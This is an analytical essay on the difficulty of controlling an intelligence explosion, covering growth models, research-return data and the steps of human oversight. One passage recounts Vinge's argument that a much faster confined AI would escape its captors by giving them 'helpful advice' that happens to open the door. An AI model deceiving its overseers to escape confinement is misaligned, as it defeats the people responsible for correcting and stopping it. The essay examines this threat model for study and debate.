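# Why a runaway technological singularity would be hard to control

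## What a runaway singularity is and what controlling it would require

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. Most writers who expect one think it would come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the AI research and speeds it up so much that years of advances happen in months or less. AI systems would design and build their own successors, which would then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement.

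For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but it now has defenders within the field of AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say, on preliminary evidence, that an explosion is possible, and they urge governments to prepare. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Others think the hypothesis is fundamentally weak, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that it depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

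### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The best-known early use of the word for technology is a single sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and early computers. In the obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

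In the magazine essay *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) observed that human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. Faster technology had therefore let people do larger things over wider areas in the same time, rather than the same things sooner. The earth's finite size was bringing that expansion to an end. In war the room to expand had already run out, and he feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weapons could prove decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure. The only safeguard he could offer was a long series of small, correct decisions. He was describing the danger that a technology moves faster than the people who have to respond to it, which could happen without superhuman AI and which he did not attribute to machines outthinking people.

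In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He said the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

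Six years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often quote the passage without this condition. Good also held that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

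Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made control the central issue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that change would then be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would compare to people roughly as people compare to animals, and the result would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

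Vinge considered the obvious remedies and rejected them. He thought laws against building such machines would fail because the military and economic advantage is so large that a country that forbids the work lets another get there first. He thought physical confinement would fail too, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give them that happened to open the door. He also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, which competition would favour.

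Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The one about confinement assumes that the confined system would be much faster than its captors and would try to escape. The two about competition show that the pressure is strong, but not that it would defeat every agreement. Vinge himself acknowledged that people initiate the singularity and can still set its starting conditions.

### Three claims under one name

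By the 2000s, "the singularity" had several meanings. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three claims. The first is that change accelerates because new technology speeds up further development; the inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. The second, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is that the future becomes unpredictable once something smarter than people exists. The third is Good's claim that intelligence improves itself in a loop.

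Mild versions of the three claims support one another, but strong versions contradict one another. Someone who predicts the technology of 2099 by extending a smooth curve cannot also hold that nobody can foresee the world after superhuman AI, or that a feedback loop will bend the curve sharply upward. Evidence for one claim also does not carry over to the next. For example, a century of steadily improving computers supports acceleration, but it is poor evidence that AI can improve AI.

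The case for loss of control depends mainly on the loop. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the word "singularity" only for that loop. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) also notes a very strict sense of the word, in which speed and intelligence become infinite in a finite time. The known laws of physics rule that out, but the case for loss of control doesn't require it, because a process only has to outpace the people in charge of it to escape their control.

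### A fast loop and a slow one

The software loop is the feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods using existing chips. Chan and colleagues describe how AI systems that get better at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it further. A company can put an improved system to work on the next one almost at once. The loop still needs compute, the processing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems, but it does not have to wait for new chips.

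A slower loop runs through hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide it into chip technology, where AI designs better chips, and chip production, where AI and robots make more of them. In the software loop, training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining one after training takes much less. In the hardware loop, factories can start on a new chip design within weeks, but at the recent pace they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist, and a new factory takes years to build. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the software loop to start first, since the work is entirely digital and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. The software loop is also harder to watch, because while outsiders can see a chip factory being built, a better training method may be known only to the company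 that uses it.

In a runaway process, the growth rate itself rises as the process goes on, until something outside it or a limit within it stops it. Feedback alone is not enough. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow by a larger amount each year, but the rate stays the same. They would be a runaway process if the bank raised the rate every time the balance grew. Whether a fully automated software loop runs away depends on the returns to research effort, r. The loop's growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

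The loop could also be limited by a bottleneck, an input or step that nobody can speed up as much as the rest. Chan and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: easy discoveries run out, experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take a long time however able the researchers are.

### The argument, premise by premise

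Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a chain of premises: there will be AI as intelligent as people, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any person, and soon after that AI far beyond it. Each holds "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of will, deliberate prevention or anything else that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have. His conclusion is about how intelligent machines become. A conclusion about control needs premises about people as well:

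1. AI can take over AI research.
2. The loop then speeds up.
3. No bottleneck stops it early.
4. People miss the warning signs or dispute them.
5. Institutions respond more slowly than the process moves.
6. Therefore people lose control of the process, or their control weakens badly.

Most philosophical criticism has focused on the second premise. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits the thesis could be false. If a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would be only about 21% however long the series continued, too little for an explosion. Thorstad's objection about growth also applies to this premise. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible and thinks the more likely obstacle is that people or machines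 never use their ability to design more intelligent systems. Deliberate prevention is one form of that obstacle, so premises 4 and 5 amount to the claim that people would not manage it in time.

Every physical process eventually reaches a limit, so the word "early" matters in premise 3. A loop that stalled after one year for lack of compute would still have outpaced a law that took three years to pass.

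Vinge guessed that the decisive event would surprise even the researchers who set it off. Chan and colleagues worry that machines could take over a large part of AI research without outsiders knowing, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

The fifth premise is von Neumann's mismatch again. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle on a reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, the decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Not everything would speed up equally, because people would still think, talk and learn at the old pace, and many institutions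 would keep their fixed calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

That illustration leaves open how far AI could also speed up the response. Chan and colleagues expect the answer to vary by field. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at machine speed. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine.

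The first three premises must all hold to produce the speed, so a sceptic needs to refute only one of them. Either premise 4 or premise 5 could be enough on its own to prevent control, because people have to both recognise the danger and remedy it in time. Anyone who accepts the first three premises and still expects people to stay in control therefore has to reject both 4 and 5.

### Control as four steps

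Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Before Good published his famous paragraph, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had stressed the importance of acting in time. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that a driver who sees a wall may hit it before reacting. Being able to switch a machine off is of little use to someone who learns too late that they should. He compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles may work perfectly but the patient cannot stand because the body does not signal where the limbs are.

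Controlling a fast process takes four steps. People have to notice that something is going wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and enforce the decision. Control fails if any one of these steps fails. Wiener's example of a failure to notice is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner, who learns about the unsaleable stock six months after production should have stopped. His example of a failure to understand is the draughts programs of his day, which after 10 to 20 hours of play and training could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. A board or a cabinet can fail to decide, even with all the facts, by arguing until it is too late to act. The sorcerer's apprentice in the fable knows that the broom must stop fetching water, but he cannot enforce that decision because he does not know the spell.

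All four steps can also succeed but come too late. The response delay, the time from a warning sign to a measure that takes effect, is the sum of the time each step takes. Suppose noticing takes one month, understanding two, deciding six and enforcing three, for a total of one year. If a system's abilities double every four months, it will be eight times as capable when the measure takes effect as it was when the warning sign appeared. In a runaway process the doublings would come closer together, so the increase would be even larger.

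There are two ways to narrow it, triggers and pacing. A trigger is a measurable condition, chosen in advance, that sets off an agreed response. It speeds up the response because people make most of the decisions before the emergency. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. Neither helps if nobody is measuring, or if nobody can make the developers comply.

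### Hard to predict and hard to control

Controlling something is different from predicting it. A dog's owner cannot tell which smell it will pull towards next, but can still keep it out of the road with a short lead. Nobody can hold back the tide, even though tables give the time of high water years ahead.

Writers on the singularity often conflate unpredictability with uncontrollability. Yudkowsky illustrates unpredictability with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, a person would have to play as well as it did, yet its operators could have cut the power at any point in the match. Vinge's step from an unforeseeable future to an uncontrollable one therefore needs separate support, such as his arguments about competition and confinement. Conversely, someone who knew the month in which an intelligence explosion would begin would have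 more time to prepare but might still be unable to stop it.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the evidence bears on the premises one at a time.

| Kind of evidence | Premises it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth models | 2 and 3 | The result depends on assumed values, above all r |
| Data on past research and industry | 2 and 3 | People did the research, not AI |
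| Company records and controlled tests | 1, and partly 3 | Companies choose what to publish; test tasks are tidier than real work |
| Oversight experiments | 4 | The systems under test are weaker than the ones at issue |
| Case reports of automated systems | 4 and 5 | Failures attract more reports than quiet successes |
| The record of laws and emergency measures | 5 | Past emergencies moved at other speeds |
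| Forecasts and surveys | 4 | A record on ordinary progress may not extend to a sudden change |

A common measure for the first premise is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures what a system can do on chosen tasks, not how much faster a whole laboratory works. Companies hold most of the data needed to connect the two. Chan and colleagues note that to estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how developers divide their spending between human staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They want governments to consider making companies report such indicators in a standard form.

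## Growth models: when the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Most mathematical work on the software loop adapts an equation from economics that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology as good ideas grow scarcer. Several recent writers have replaced the researchers in this equation with AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this work and argues that its most dramatic results depend partly on a simplification about time.

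### The basic equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Let S be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.5, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about a quarter unless research effort rises to compensate.

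As long as people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation the researchers are copies of the AI system itself, so on a fixed stock of compute S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of S makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ · A^(−β), which is A^(λ−β). Better software now pushes the growth rate up through λ and down through β, and the returns to research effort compare the two: r = λ/β. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in the same cases.)

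Researchers can also estimate this ratio from past data. Software grows at a steady rate only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, and each doubling of effort then produces λ/β doublings of software. If software doubled 1.5 times for every doubling of effort, r is about 1.5. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are above 1, with wide margins of error.

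Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it, which gives these totals:

| Exponents | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 times as long | 23 months | 35 months | 43 months |
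| λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | 1 | the same | 30 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times as long | 40 months | 10 years | 50 years |

The loops look similar over the first few doublings. Even the fading loop improves software 32-fold in under three and a half years. The starting pace also matters a great deal, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a separate parameter for how much faster software improves at the moment AI takes over the research. If the first doubling took one month, every time in the table would be one sixth as long, and the fading loop would reach a thousandfold gain in about 20 months.

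A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. The AI researchers in this model become more numerous but no more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

When r is 1.5, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The total is 6 months ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months using the unrounded ratio. According to the equation, unlimited doublings would occur within that time. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the curve that leads to it a hyperbola.

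Readers don't have to believe the last part of the curve. By the sixtieth doubling, under the equation, the next one takes little more than an hour, far less than it takes to train a large model. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field thinks A would actually become infinite. Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must become important before that point, and he suggests reading this one the same way.

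The hyperbola can still describe the earlier growth well. It might fit for only a few years yet cover a thousandfold rise in capability. Ord lists several ceilings that could end the rise, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and gaps in the training data. He warns against assuming that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, since it might stall much sooner.

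An earlier forecast of hyperbolic growth failed. Thorstad recounts that a well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over 8 billion. The curve fit past data well, but the model did not account for the later fall in birth rates.

### Thorstad's doubts and Chalmers's thesis

Thorstad thinks the population model shows how much an advocate of the singularity has to prove. The advocate must show that fast growth will last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, not just that AI is improving quickly now. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow. Something that doubles every two years, for example, takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles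 in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and wants correspondingly strong evidence for them.

His main positive reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. For example, US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

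That decline does not settle the matter for AI, because β already accounts for it. In an automated software loop, every improvement enlarges the research workforce, whereas a new drug does not add to the number of people looking for drugs. The loop speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. But this does not answer Thorstad's demand for evidence about the whole climb. The table assumes that λ and β stay constant across a millionfold gain, and nobody has data from anywhere near that range.

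Chalmers's thesis that design ability keeps pace with intelligence roughly means that r is at least 1. In support, he argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's work leads to nothing comparable. The example shows that small differences can matter a great deal at the start of a field, when large discoveries are within reach. It is weaker evidence about a field in which machines have already used up the easier ideas in achieving a thousandfold improvement.

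Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author answer the sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. That seems right about control, since Thorstad disputes the prospect of machines as far above people as people are above mice, and people could lose control of much less capable machines.

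### Compute as a substitute or a complement

The basic equation leaves out experiments, which need compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace S with a combination of research labour and compute, and ask how well one can substitute for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, like trains and planes for a traveller, and complements if it is below 1, like cars and drivers for a taxi firm. A firm with ten cars gains little from its hundredth driver.

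Both possibilities are plausible for AI research. Researchers who design experiments carefully can learn as much from fewer or smaller ones, which would make labour a substitute for compute. But somebody eventually has to test each idea, and some tests only work at large scale.

With compute held fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, the loop explodes when λ is greater than β, as before.
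- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in the combination. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the loop speeds up only if compute has less than a third of the weight.
- If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually stop helping, and the loop explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

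The further σ is below 1, the sooner extra researchers stop helping. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, ten times as many researchers give 1.8 times the effective research effort, and an unlimited number would only double it. If σ is 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original effort, although getting close to it would take an enormous workforce. Because the inputs are complements, acceleration can't continue forever in either case, but with σ at 0.9 the speed-up before the ceiling could be very large. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in two ways and got opposite answers.

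### Work that nobody can speed up

A similar limit applies to the tasks within a research project. Suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed. The project now takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of its former time, a 9.2-fold gain. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to tenfold. Automating 99% of the work at the original 100-fold speedup would give a 50-fold gain, so at this stage automating more tasks speeds up the project far more than doing the same tasks faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) builds a general model around the same quantities: the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

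According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his paper, Thorstad uses this limit to argue against the singularity hypothesis. He reasons that no algorithm runs faster than its slowest component, so a single bottleneck would be enough to stop an intelligence explosion. But the arithmetic shows only that the speed-up has a cap if humans must still do a fixed part of the work. That rules out unlimited growth, but a tenfold cap would still fit ten years of research into one. The human part may also shrink if AI later learns the tasks it could not do at first.

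The result also depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. The calculation above assumes it can't, because every project needs every task in fixed proportions. Many economic models instead use the Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies the tasks' contributions and allows some substitution between them. Under that formula, the same automation gives a gain of 100^0.9, or about 63-fold. If AI were a million times faster at the automated 90% of tasks, the fixed-proportions calculation would still give about a tenfold gain, while the Cobb-Douglas formula would give a gain of about 250,000-fold.

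### Steps that take a fixed time

In the basic equation, improvements feed back at every instant, but real systems improve in rounds. In each round, researchers find a better method, train a model with it and start using the new model. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and he argues that most growth models leave it out.

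A growth curve can be steep because each round of improvement adds a lot or because each round is short. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvements become. Ord proves that a singularity can occur only if both the rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time and the improvements stay large enough that A does not level off.

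In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they design, and they take two years to double computer speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and by the end of the fourth year they have completed infinitely many doublings. This result no longer holds if each doubling requires a step that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as building a factory.

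Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time, or the length of one round of improvement, arbitrarily close to zero. A round takes seconds when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, months when the change is a better way of training the underlying model, and decades when it is a new way of making chips. The quickest rounds change only a small part of the system, and he expects their gains to run out soon if the rest stays the same.

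He finds it quite plausible that an explosion would go through phases. At first, AI capabilities grow exponentially at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens the generation time, which raises the growth rate. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, and then flattens out as A nears a ceiling. If so, growth is runaway only in the middle phase, although the fast exponential phase that follows may be no easier to control.

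A floor has mixed effects on oversight. Three-month training runs, for example, would give people regular chances to test new systems. But if the gain per round keeps growing, each release is a bigger jump than the one before, and Ord points out that larger jumps leave society without the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

### Limits to working in parallel

Another limit is that λ may not be constant. If it were, doubling the number of researchers would always speed progress up by the same proportion, whether there were a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because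 they would have to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

In his model, usable research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. He calls the second "parallelization technology" and gives the example of software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

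A measured value of r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed compute, but a value above 1 is no longer enough to establish one, because the measurements were made when researchers were scarce and coordination was seldom the main limit.

AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their logs. Trammell expects that this could allow a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work at once, but not an unlimited one. But copies also think alike, and he remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

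The same disagreement came up in the forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, where a commenter objected that two copies of an AI system are not like two different researchers, because both have the same ideas and training. Davidson's co-author replied with the example of a company that could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would bring no new background, but they could retrain, while a company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept less and less able ones. The commenter granted that the contributions of a few Avas would add up well, but expected a firm made entirely of Avas to share all her blind spots.

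Both sides could be right at different scales, and an experiment could help settle this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, for a fixed period. The experimenters would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then test how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

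### Loops that feed each other

The models so far keep compute fixed. If AI also improves chips and helps to produce them, the added compute can strengthen a weak software loop. In a simple case, the AI workforce equals software efficiency times compute, and the same workforce improves both. Suppose each doubling of the workforce eventually yields 0.75 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of compute. Either loop would fade on its own. Together they yield 1.25 doublings of the workforce for each doubling, so the combined loop speeds up.

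Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the feedback loop across a whole economy. In their model, a gain in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive when these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

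Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that explosive growth would follow if AI took over 13% of tasks in every sector, and that 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing final goods, because returns have diminished much less in hardware than in other sectors.

The 13% threshold depends on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which tasks still done by humans never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider such bottlenecks important. When they include them, additional AI workers add less and less, and growth fades unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Just above the threshold, output could also take many decades to diverge. They describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

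Researchers disagree about which loop matters most. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025) gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65% and chip production about 80%. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, find that automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not. The loops that seem most likely to accelerate therefore include the slower ones that run through factories.

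### How much a model can settle

A growth model can show that a set of assumptions leads to acceleration and identify which quantities are worth measuring, but it cannot supply their values. Near the threshold, small errors in those values reverse the prediction. With λ at 0.6, the loop speeds up if β is 0.55 and fades if β is 0.65, a difference that rough data on AI progress could easily hide. Over a limited range, though, the reversal may matter little. If the first doubling takes six months, the accelerating loop reaches a thousandfold gain after 52 months and the fading one after about 70.

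Watching the growth rate would not settle the question either. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord notes that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity, even though the first few months resemble the start of a hyperbola. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the process. Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times as well.

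The choice of measure can mislead too. A system's time horizon could become infinite simply because it had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task tested. It might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas.

These uncertainties do not make automated research safe to ignore, because a feedback loop can be dangerous without running away. Ord gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which does not depend on r and leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged. Each year would then bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade.

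## Data from past research and industry: which bottlenecks would hold

Economists have measured how research gets harder over time in fields from farming to computer chips. The record for AI is much shorter and covers research done almost entirely by people, so using it to predict a fully automated software loop means assuming that machines would run into the same obstacles.

### Ideas that get harder to find

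*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

They found a similar pattern in the US economy as a whole and in drug development. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity grew no faster than before. On those figures, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. In their *Online Appendix*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) found that research effort on new drugs rose ninefold after 1970. New drugs per unit of effort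 fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of the starting level by 2014.

A feedback loop can still speed up while ideas get harder to find. Whether it does depends on r, defined here as the number of doublings in output that each doubling of research effort produces. Over four decades, chip research rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for the US economy and between 0.1 and 0.2 for corn yields. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their diminishing returns were among the weakest in the study. Chip progress still didn't run away, because people had to do the research.

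The figure of 5 is too high for a software loop on fixed hardware because it counts all research spending, including equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour increases. Research can also get easier for a while before it gets harder. In two categories of cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that the results from each unit of effort rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. AI research could still be in such an early phase, although nobody would know until it ended.

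### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They approximated research effort by counting the papers on each area in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. To measure the results of that research, they used existing estimates of how fast the software becomes more efficient. For language models, for example, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year.

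The central estimates for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so the loop would speed up in all three after full automation. But the 90% ranges are wide. The range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two areas run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, both of which include values at which the loop would fade.

These ranges don't account for errors in the method itself. Counting papers by area misses ideas borrowed from other areas. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which pass information around a layer of a network and came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each area, so they also had to assume that software improves steadily.

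Some of the errors probably make the estimates too high and others too low. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to better software may have depended on the rapid growth in compute over the same years. If so, r would be lower with compute held fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools, and including them could raise r.

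In September 2026, Chan and colleagues projected the pace of progress using the average of the estimates for the three areas, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They started from the present pace, at which better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

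The value of 1.40 for λ is the weak point, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone, but the time to a tenfold pace depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same ratio, it takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 37 months if λ is 0.6. A tenfold pace within three years would still be very fast by a government's standards, but 1.5 years is near the fast end of what these data support, unless automation also brings an immediate jump in speed.

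The calculation also assumes that r stays the same while software improves about 500-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect "growth spurts" that end sooner. Some kinds of improvement have a low ceiling. If the code that runs a model's arithmetic uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed. AI may also improve one part of the work but not another. If each part uses half the compute and AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Research judgement could be a part that AI doesn't improve.

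### Many more researchers on the same computers

Full automation would make research labour plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. This figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level AI needs about as much computing power as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Even 2 million AI researchers, the low end of the estimate, would have to share the computers on which those thousands now run their experiments.

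Ho and Whitfill tried to account for this with data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because it took up about two thirds of the research budget, and they got an r of just under 1. They then considered what happens when compute stops growing and only labour increases. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, only labour's third of the weight still counts. That cuts every central estimate to a third, from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop fades.

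The answer depends on how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and software efficiency both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They also list estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year, which would raise the return to about 2.1. Dividing that by three to account for fixed compute would still bring it below 1.

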